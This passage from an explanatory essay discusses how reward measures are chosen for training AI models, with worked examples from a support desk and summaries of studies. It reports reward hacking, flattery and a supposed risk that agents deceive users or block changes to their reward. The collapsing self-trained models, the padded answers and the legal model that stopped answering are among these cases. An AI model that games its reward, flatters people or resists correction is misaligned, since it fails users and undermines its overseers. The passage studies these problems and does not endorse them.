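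An organisation that has written a measure down need not have the machine take it literally. In inverse reward design, which researchers proposed in 2017, the machine treats the written reward as a clue to what its designer wanted. It asks which goals would have made this reward a sensible choice in the situations the designer had in mind. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | goal) × P(goal)

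where ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if, in the situations she was considering, it leads to behaviour that serves her goal.

For example, the engineers at the support desk wrote the seven-day rule with ordinary software faults in mind. For those faults, a ticket that stays closed usually means the customer's problem is solved, so the rule would have made sense whether the engineers wanted closed tickets or solved problems. If a customer reports that someone has stolen her account, closing the ticket quickly may be the wrong thing to do, and the rule is not evidence that the engineers would want it. An assistant that knows this can act cautiously or pass the ticket to a person.

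This depends on the assistant knowing which situations the engineers had in mind, and on the engineers having chosen a rule that worked well in those situations. If they copied the rule from another company without much thought, the assistant will mistake an arbitrary choice for evidence of their goal. The true goal must also be among those the assistant considers, since no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

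Designers can give the machine more evidence of what they want by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. The machine then combines these rewards, so designers don't have to find one that works everywhere, but they still have to choose the environments.

In an assistance game, a machine and a person both work towards the person's goal, which only the person knows, and perhaps only roughly. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward first and then acts on it, but here the machine does both together, so it can choose an action partly for what it would learn about the goal.

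Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a customer wants a refund and a 30 percent chance that she wants a replacement. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one costs 20. A question costs 2 because it wastes the customer's time, but she will answer it correctly. Choosing the refund immediately is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average, while asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the assistant should ask. Being switched off can be informative in the same way. As Milli explains, the machine should infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad by the person's standards.

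The assistant defers only while it is uncertain. If it were 98 percent sure of the refund, acting immediately would be worth 9.4, and it would not ask. Not asking is reasonable if the 98 percent is right, but an assistant with a poor model of its customers can become sure of the wrong thing and stop asking when a question would help most. Milli's account shows that assistance games still need a model of how people's actions relate to their goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

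The simple version also includes only one person. The refund might suit the customer but not the company, and the mathematics does not determine whose goal the assistant should serve.

### AI judges and written rubrics

Collecting people's judgements is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model's judgements instead. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices train a reward model, much as the contractors' choices did at OpenAI.

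This brings back the written measure in a looser form. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is much easier to write than a formula for harm, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training then optimises the policy for one model's approximation of human values, and the policy can inherit that model's blind spots.

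A rubric leaves the judge less room. It lists criteria for answers to a particular request and gives each a weight. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their weights divided by the total. Suppose the support desk writes this rubric for customers who want to reset a password:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct steps | 3 |
| Warns that the reset signs out other devices | 2 |
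| Does not ask for the current password | 5 |

An answer that gives the correct steps and the warning, but also asks for the customer's password, scores 5/10, the same as an answer that says only "Sorry, I can't help with that". The company presumably does not think these equally good. It could give zero to any answer that asks for a password, but someone has to notice the tie first.

Rubrics can still be useful as rewards where no automatic check exists. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubric scores for medical and scientific questions, and got better results than when the reward was an AI judge's single overall rating of each answer.

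A machine can also write the rubric. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, gave a language model records of AI agents attempting tasks, along with whether each attempt had succeeded. The model repeatedly revised a rubric until a judge using it agreed better with the true outcomes. The researchers then compared the finished rubric with a general-purpose judge on new attempts, including conversations in a customer-service simulator.

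The general-purpose judge passed 17.3 percent of the failed customer-service attempts, and the new rubric passed 11.5 percent. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as often, but it is a reduction of a third, and the difference is only three conversations. The rubric's overall agreement with the true outcomes was not significantly better. The study tested the rubric only as a judge and did not train an agent to score highly on it, so the result gives little evidence of how reliable the rubric would be as a reward.

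The researchers still relied on a written measure, although they did not write the rubric. The simulator checked whether an attempt had succeeded by comparing its final database with a correct one, which someone had to specify.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton object that a person who rates a machine's proposed action usually does so before seeing its consequences. A machine that learns from such ratings may never discover a good idea that the raters fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on what happens afterwards, such as a student's exam results or whether the person who eats a cake likes the taste.

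The user would still guide the choice of reward. If she asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. If she then says she feels exhausted, the network would change the combination. The assistant learns to improve the measurements, while the network learns to choose measurements that satisfy her. Silver and Sutton hope that a little feedback from the user can guide a great deal of learning from the world.

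Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 reply that this leaves the central problem unsolved. A capable agent that learns to maximise the user's approval may get it by deceiving or manipulating her. It may also try to prevent her from changing the reward, because its current plans could score badly under a new one. Developers normally fix such problems by watching for bad behaviour and adjusting the reward. Byrnes thinks this will fail once an agent can hide its behaviour or do something that nobody can undo.

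His objection is strongest for powerful agents with a lot of freedom. A fitness app that can only suggest walks has few ways to manipulate anyone, and the user will probably notice if its advice makes her ill. But even weak systems can learn to please people instead of helping them, as OpenAI found with a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Silver and Sutton's proposal improves on ratings that people give in advance, because an exam result contains information that a rater's guess about a lesson does not. But it still depends on the user's judgement, since her satisfaction decides which results count.

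### What the organisation still decides

Each method replaces part of the written measure with evidence from people or the world, but leaves several choices open.

| Method | Whose judgements? | What question do they answer? | How are disagreements combined? | What errors does it assume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The people it observes | What do you do in this situation? | Usually by fitting one reward to everyone | Random slips, or biases that the designer lists |
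| Preference training | Hired labellers or users | Which answer is better, under these instructions? | In one score, with β affecting how far the majority wins | Random slips, most often between similar answers |
| Inverse reward design | The designers of the written reward | Which reward works in these situations? | The basic version has one designer | The reward may fail in situations the designer did not consider |
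| Assistance games | The person the machine helps | Whatever the machine asks, or the person corrects | The basic version has one person | Whatever the model of the person includes |
| AI judges | The authors of the principles, and the judge's developers | Does this answer meet the criteria? | By weights or an order of priority | Often none: the judge's reading counts as correct |
| Rewards from the world | Users, and whoever chooses the available signals | Are you happy with the results? | By a separate reward for each user, within common limits | The signals may be wrong, but the user will notice |

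An organisation therefore does not have to write its whole measure down. OpenAI trained a useful assistant from people's rankings, which contained judgements that its researchers could not have put into a formula.

The weaker claim, that people must supply something that determines the measure, still holds. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that examples of behaviour are not enough, however many there are. Someone must also supply assumptions about what the examples mean, including which of them are mistakes.

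These assumptions can come from outside the organisation, as the values in a ready-made language model do. But the support company would still have to tell an AI judge whether a customer who leaves satisfied with a wrong answer counts as a success.

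## Can the machine supply its own measure?

The methods so far take their evidence from a driver, a labeller or an exam result, all of which are outside the model being trained. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with no outside grader. The model attempts a problem, a program computes a reward from the model's outputs alone, and reinforcement learning trains the model to increase that reward. If this worked in general, an organisation would only have to supply questions.

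Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because researchers can check afterwards whether the model really improved.

### Agreement and confidence

One internal signal is agreement. The model answers the same question several times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The program must be able to tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that this kind of voting does not work for long free-form answers.

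The other signal is confidence. At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ p ln p

When only two pieces are possible, an even split of probability between them has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. Prabhudesai and colleagues average the entropy over the whole answer and reward the model for keeping that average low. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, self-certainty, which is how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread.

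A model's consistency and confidence can both be measured without knowing the correct answer. Each is useful only if it tends to be higher when the model is right.

### What nine votes can do

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it nine times independently. If each attempt is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

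where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right.

| Chance that each attempt is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2% |

Voting amplifies the answer the model already tends to give, so it does better than a single attempt when the model is usually right and worse when it is usually wrong.

Training on the votes strengthens this tendency. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, using the KL penalty from preference training but measuring it from the current policy. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β is 1 and a wrong answer starts with 60 percent of the attempts. If each round reached the best policy, that answer's share would rise to 80 percent, then 92, then 97. Real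 training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Co-RL* for a simplified model with one question and two answers. Training takes the chance of a right answer to 1 if it starts above one half, and to 0 if it starts below. Real questions usually have many wrong answers, so a correct answer can win the vote with less than half of the attempts. For example, a correct answer that comes up 40 percent of the time will win, given enough attempts, if three wrong answers share the rest equally.

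He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on the other three.

### Early gains

The first results of training without a grader were impressive, although this evidence suggests it should achieve little. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained separate copies on correct answers, majority votes and self-certainty. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved.

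| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, training on majority votes matched training on correct answers, and training on self-certainty came close. Training on self-certainty also improved the model's programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model became more confident by writing out more of its reasoning, and that this habit carried over to programming.

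Part of the gain came from learning to answer in a usable form. A smaller model in the same study went from 0.2 percent to 71.1 percent on the school problems, and it can't have learned that much arithmetic without seeing a single correct answer. Before training, it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested how much such effects matter. They rewarded one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for putting its answer in the expected format, and another copy at random. Each copy averaged 52.8 percent over five tests, up from 50.2 percent before training. A copy rewarded for low entropy, meaning high confidence in its own output, averaged 57.7 percent. Learning the format could therefore account for about a third of the gain from confidence. For four of the five tests, the model had trained on the test questions, though without their answers.

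### How wrong votes can push the right way

He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, and trained it to agree with those answers. The model still got better at other competition problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

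Wilson and colleagues compared the change that majority votes would produce in five Qwen and Llama models with the change that correct answers would produce. After correcting for the chance selection of problems, they found that the two pointed the same way, within the margin of error. The changes from correct answers had a direction in common, while the errors from wrong votes had almost none, so the errors mostly cancelled. Similarly, a hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times the size of one push, but in unrelated directions they add up to only about 10 times.

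They then reversed some of the correct rewards and used the cosine to compare the resulting change to the model with the change the correct rewards would produce. The cosine is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing about 20 percent of the rewards at random left it at about 1. Reversing a similar share, chosen as the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. When 31 percent were reversed by this rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

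An organisation therefore cannot judge from the error rate alone whether a reward is safe to train on. Suppose the support desk's assistant chooses from a list of fixes and tends to recommend reinstalling the software whatever the fault. Its attempts will agree on the same bad advice across hundreds of tickets, and those errors will add up.

Training on votes also improved the model less than training on correct answers, even though the votes pointed each step in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps and took the majority of its 64 answers to each test problem. The majority answer was right on 74.7 percent of problems before training, 77.2 percent after training on votes, and 84.5 percent after training on correct answers. Small errors seem to build up from step to step, and 20 steps is a very short run.

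### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They took a majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. On two sets of training problems, the self-trained model at its best did about as well as a copy trained on correct answers. On a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, the two copies improved together at first. The self-trained copy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the other kept improving.

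The reward jumped as the accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Its attempts now agreed, so they earned close to the full reward. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the measure in a way that fails the goal. The training procedure had worked as designed, since giving the same answer to every question maximises a reward for agreement.

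He and colleagues compared five internal rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and found three patterns of failure:

- **Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, but accuracy eventually fell.
- **Very short answers.** One reward multiplied together the probabilities of all the pieces in an answer. If each piece has a probability of 0.9, ten pieces score 0.35 and a hundred pieces score 0.00003, so the model learned to write as little as possible.
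- **Repetition.** Two rewards averaged the model's certainty over the whole answer. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model could raise its average by padding its answers with it.

Changing the training settings altered the timing of the collapse but almost never prevented it. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The model did stay stable when it was trained on 128 or fewer problems, probably because its answers to each problem soon agreed with one another and it had little left to learn. A company could therefore use the method to adapt a model to a small set of questions it needs answered now.

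The choice of model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models specialised in mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although Zhao and colleagues had reported gains on several model families. The collapses came with prolonged training, so a shorter run might have looked successful.

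Keeping the measure from changing along with the model worked in one study and failed in another. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on all the problems in advance and then trained on those fixed answers, which kept training stable. Zhao and colleagues instead scored answers by the confidence of a frozen copy of the original model, and this failed after about 100 steps. The model had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. The results probably differ because a reward based on fixed votes depends only on the final answer, while a confidence score depends on the whole text, which gives the model far more ways to raise it.

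Yang and colleagues instead have two models score each other, rewarding each for matching the other's majority answer. In their simplified theory, both models end up right if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.2 would therefore end up right with a partner at 0.9, but with a partner at 0.7 both would end up wrong, even though the partner would have ended up right by itself.

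In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.9 percent across seven tests after training on its own votes, and 57.9 percent after training on correct answers. It reached 58.3 percent when it trained with a Llama model and one of the two saw reworded questions. Pairs of models that disagreed more tended to gain more, which fits the idea that shared errors are the main danger.

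### Predicting the next piece of text

Pretraining is a much older and more successful way to train without a grader. The text shows whether each prediction was right, so nobody has to score the predictions, and the same loss works for poems, contracts and computer code.

But this measure comes from outside the machine. He and colleagues class it as an external reward, because the text supplies an answer that does not depend on the model's state. That makes it much harder to game, since a model can't improve its predictions of a finished book by making its outputs agree with one another. Some newer methods extend the idea to reinforcement learning. They have the model reason before it predicts, and reward it according to how much the reasoning improved the prediction.

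Training a model to predict still doesn't specify the organisation's goal. Suppose the support company trains a model on old tickets in which staff needlessly told 30 percent of customers with a certain fault to reinstall the software. If nothing else in the tickets helps predict which customers got this advice, the model minimises its loss by giving the advice a probability of 0.3. The model has then learned what the staff did, including how often they were wrong, because the loss treats their mistakes no differently from their correct replies.

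The loss also gives every piece of text the same weight, however much it matters. Giving the right digit in a refund a probability of 0.1 adds exactly as much to the loss as giving 0.1 to the right word in a greeting. The company would care much more about the refund. It could give some pieces more weight, but then it would be specifying part of the measure.

### What people still supplied

In the experiments with internal rewards, the researchers chose the signal, and their choice affected the results. Rewarding the product of the probabilities led to uselessly short answers, while self-certainty worked for longer. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it good at picking out high-quality answers, and establishing that requires some other way of judging quality.

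Rahman and colleagues also used the correct answers to choose the tasks. They had each model attempt every candidate problem 16 times and kept only the problems that it solved at least once but not every time. To make majority voting work on a Llama model where it had failed, they first trained the model on a large amount of mathematical text and on worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer.

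Someone also had to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could stop near peak performance using 1 percent of their hardest training set, or about 170 problems with known answers. A test proposed by He and colleagues measures how long a model can train on its own votes before it collapses. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the rewards that correct answers would have given.

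All the studies used known answers to show that their methods had worked. The reward in the collapsed runs looked excellent, so a team that had only the reward to judge by would have concluded that training was going well.

The experiments show that an organisation can sometimes improve a model without telling it which answers are right. This counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, that the organisation must write its measure down, but not against the weaker claim that someone must choose one. The successes come mostly from mathematics, where the correct answer is the same for everyone and the model has already been trained on a lot of text that points towards it. The right choice between a refund and a replacement depends on what the company wants, so if the assistant chooses a refund in nine attempts out of nine, the company has learned only what the assistant tends to do.

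## How does the choice of measure shape what the model learns?

Two sensible measures for the same task can produce models that behave quite differently. Suppose the support desk wants to tell customers how long a certain repair will take. The last five repairs took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 minutes, and nothing in the tickets helps to predict which will be slow. The model must therefore give every customer the same forecast, and the best forecast depends on how training measures errors.

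### The mean and the median

Under squared error, the loss for each repair is the square of the distance between the forecast and the actual time. The forecast with the lowest average loss is the mean, 10 minutes. Under absolute error, the loss is the distance itself, and the best forecast is the median, 3 minutes.

Raising the forecast from 3 minutes to 4 brings it a minute closer to two of the repairs but a minute further from the other three, so the total absolute error rises. This is true however long the slowest repair took. Squared error penalises a large miss much more heavily, so the 40-minute repair pulls the forecast up to 10 minutes, where the misses balance. That forecast is 30 minutes too low for the slowest repair and, in total, 30 minutes too high for the other four.

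Two other common measures give two more answers:

| Measure of error | Best forecast for these repairs |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 10 minutes |
| Absolute error | 3 minutes |
| Absolute percentage error (distance divided by the actual time) | 2 minutes |
| Relative error (distance divided by the forecast) | 40 minutes |

A manager staffing a hundred of these repairs needs the 10-minute figure, because they will take about 1,000 minutes altogether. A customer deciding whether to stay on the line may find the 3-minute figure more useful.

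A badly matched measure can also make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and by far the lowest absolute percentage error, while the optimist had the lowest relative error.

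Percentage error favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent of the outcome, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used percentage error.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a naive method forecast infectious diseases with lower absolute error and absolute percentage error than a statistical model. The model's forecasts were means, which are optimal for squared error but not necessarily for those two measures. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to judge mean forecasts by absolute error, since a forecaster who had known the measure would have reported the median.

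Gneiting concludes that anyone who wants a single-number forecast must either announce the scoring rule in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and then score forecasts with a rule that suits it. This supports the hypothesis that the organisation must tell the machine how it will measure performance, because "the best forecast" is undefined until someone chooses a rule or a quantity.

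Naming the quantity is not always enough. Suppose the desk wants to know the average length of the slowest 5 percent of repairs. Banks call this kind of quantity conditional value-at-risk when they measure their worst losses. Gneiting shows that, for this kind of quantity, no scoring rule always makes the true value the best forecast.

The problem also arises in image analysis. A blog post, *Problems with measuring performance in Machine Learning*, describes two programs that find lemons in a photograph. The usual measure compares a program's outline with a person's, dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. One program scored 0.909 and the other 0.119, so a laboratory would keep the first. But the customer wanted to count lemons to estimate a harvest, and of the 51 lemons in the picture, the first program found 39 and the second found 47. The example is deliberately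 exaggerated, but a laboratory could easily make this mistake if it did not ask how the customer would use the results.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the measure to make many small changes to the probabilities of different behaviours. Suppose the support assistant can handle a certain fault in two ways. If it closes the ticket unsolved and these customers all give up without reopening it, it scores 1.0. If it solves the problem, one in five customers reopens the ticket to say thank you, so it scores 0.8 on average.

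A simple policy for this choice has two adjustable numbers, a for closing the ticket unsolved and b for solving it. The softmax formula turns them into a probability:

P(close unsolved) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both numbers start at 0, so each behaviour has a probability of 50 percent and the average score is 0.9. A policy-gradient step changes each number by

step size × probability of the behaviour × (its score − average score)

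With a step size of 1, a rises by 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.05, and b changes by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.05. The probability of closing the ticket unsolved is now about 52.5 percent.

That is the average effect of a step. Real training estimates it from a sample of attempts, so individual steps are noisier. Repeating the average step raises the probability to 90 percent after about 33 steps and 99 percent after about 270, and it keeps rising towards 100. The assistant ends up hardly ever solving the problem, even though solving it scored almost as well. If the scores had been 1.0 and 0.98, training would have moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

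The KL penalty used in preference training would stop this process partway. With β at 0.1, the best policy would close the ticket unsolved 88 percent of the time. The penalty limits the damage without changing which behaviour the training favours.

The update only makes one behaviour more likely than another, so none of this requires the assistant to care about its score. Whether a model ever adopts a measure as its own aim is a separate question.

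### Why language models guess

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace part of the problem to the measures developers use, first in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The measure first shapes what the model learns in pretraining, where the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text. A model whose training text never included a person's birthday can still learn that a sentence about a birthday continues with a date, so it supplies one.

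Kalai and colleagues relate this to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do it by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning that they match how often things are true, the model will produce errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge the ones it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

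Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing maximises its expected score even when p is 0.01. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade this way.

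Benchmark scores shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and which models to release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore choose o4-mini, which guesses instead of abstaining.

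The effect is more direct when developers train on verifiable rewards, since the right-or-wrong grade is then itself the training signal.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a wrong answer lose L points, while abstaining still earns 0. Answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is more than 0 only when p > L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

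L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for wrong answers at a confidence threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60 percent confident loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80 percent confident gains 0.2. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for abstaining.

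Setting the penalty, like setting the bank's threshold for card fraud, means comparing the harm from different outcomes, so the right t depends on what a mistake would do. The support desk might accept a guess about where to find a menu, but not about which files a customer can safely delete. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess in a quiz and hold back when an error would have serious consequences, as people do.

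They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

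Without that safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though each question stated the penalty for a mistake. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The experiment changed the instructions at test time, not the training, so it doesn't show how much of the models' guessing came from right-or-wrong grading. But it is hard to dispute that such grading rewards guessing. More knowledge will not remove this incentive, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

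*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) builds a similar incentive into training. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty based on the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. A model whose answer has a 30 percent chance of being right does best by reporting 0.3, which earns 0.09 on average. If it claimed to be certain, it would average −0.4.

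If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, it scores p² on average, so the model always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a reported confidence of zero, would avoid the penalty but score exactly 0.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Right-or-wrong grading leads a model to answer too often. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, got the opposite result when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

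The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences. If four attempts earn 1.0 and four earn 0.8, the results are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards were 1.0 and 0.99. A measure that scores a bad behaviour only slightly above a good one can therefore push a policy towards it as hard as a measure that scores it far above.

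During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk then used 320 questions from outside the training set to compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses that give a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
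| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The model had almost stopped answering. Of the answers it did give, 65.7 percent were right, up from 55.6 percent, but there were only about 35, too few to show that it could still do legal reasoning.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked correctness during training, without rewarding it. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The average score stayed near zero throughout, although the model was becoming almost useless, which plain accuracy would have revealed immediately. The score changed little because the model's original answers were not much better than coin tosses and averaged only about 0.1, while giving hardly any answers averaged about 0.03. The scale is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1, under which a model that is about 50 percent sure loses nothing by not answering.

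Sahoo and Shenk's proof that avoiding commitment is the best response to such a reward shows only that short answers earn less. It assumes that a model can write equally long and ornate text with or without an answer. Under that assumption, a long essay that ends in a clear "yes" earns exactly as much as the same essay without it. The proof is therefore weak support for the view that the model learned to avoid committing itself.

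A limit on response length may explain much of the result. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The reward for length continued up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the model may have run out of room before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this from a learned tendency not to answer, and that they tested one model with one random starting point. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help to distinguish the two explanations.

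Either way, the reward did not encourage the model to leave room for an answer. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a bare "yes" scored about −1.1 and the model's late responses about 1.0, so a bonus for correctness would have had to exceed roughly 2 points to make a short answer competitive. They also suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length.

### Ninety-nine to one

The legal reward left out what mattered. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that it can also backfire to train a model on exactly what the organisation cares about, with every mistake weighted by the harm it does.

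Their main example is a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences a patient, while a missed case could kill one. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case 99 times as bad. Engineers often put this judgement into the loss, by giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of the others. Autor and colleagues compared two ways of using the weights:

- **Weighted training** uses the 99-to-1 weights in the loss from the start.
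- **Adjustment afterwards** trains the model on the ordinary, unweighted loss and applies the weights to its finished predictions.

If q is the model's probability of pneumonia and there are only two possibilities, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + (1 − q))

A probability of 1 percent becomes 50 percent, and a probability of 20 percent becomes 96 percent. The hospital therefore treats an X-ray as showing pneumonia whenever the original probability is above 1 percent.

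They ran both methods on several chest conditions, using a deep neural network. They also ran them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, using a newer type of network called a vision transformer. For the photographs, they gave the extra weight to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives the weighted loss on test images, averaged over five training runs, where lower is better.

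| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted training | Adjustment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Adjustment afterwards beat weighted training on the weighted loss every time, by 7 percent for pneumonia and 27 percent for cats, even though weighted training used that loss as its objective. For every class except infiltration, the worst run with adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. Adjustment also did better when the weights for the X-rays depended on how rare each condition was.

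The final decisions improved less than the probabilities. On a scale that gives correct classifications the same weights, the score for pneumonia decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309, while the scores for enlarged hearts and infiltration did not change on average. This is unsurprising, since many changes in a probability do not move it across the threshold.

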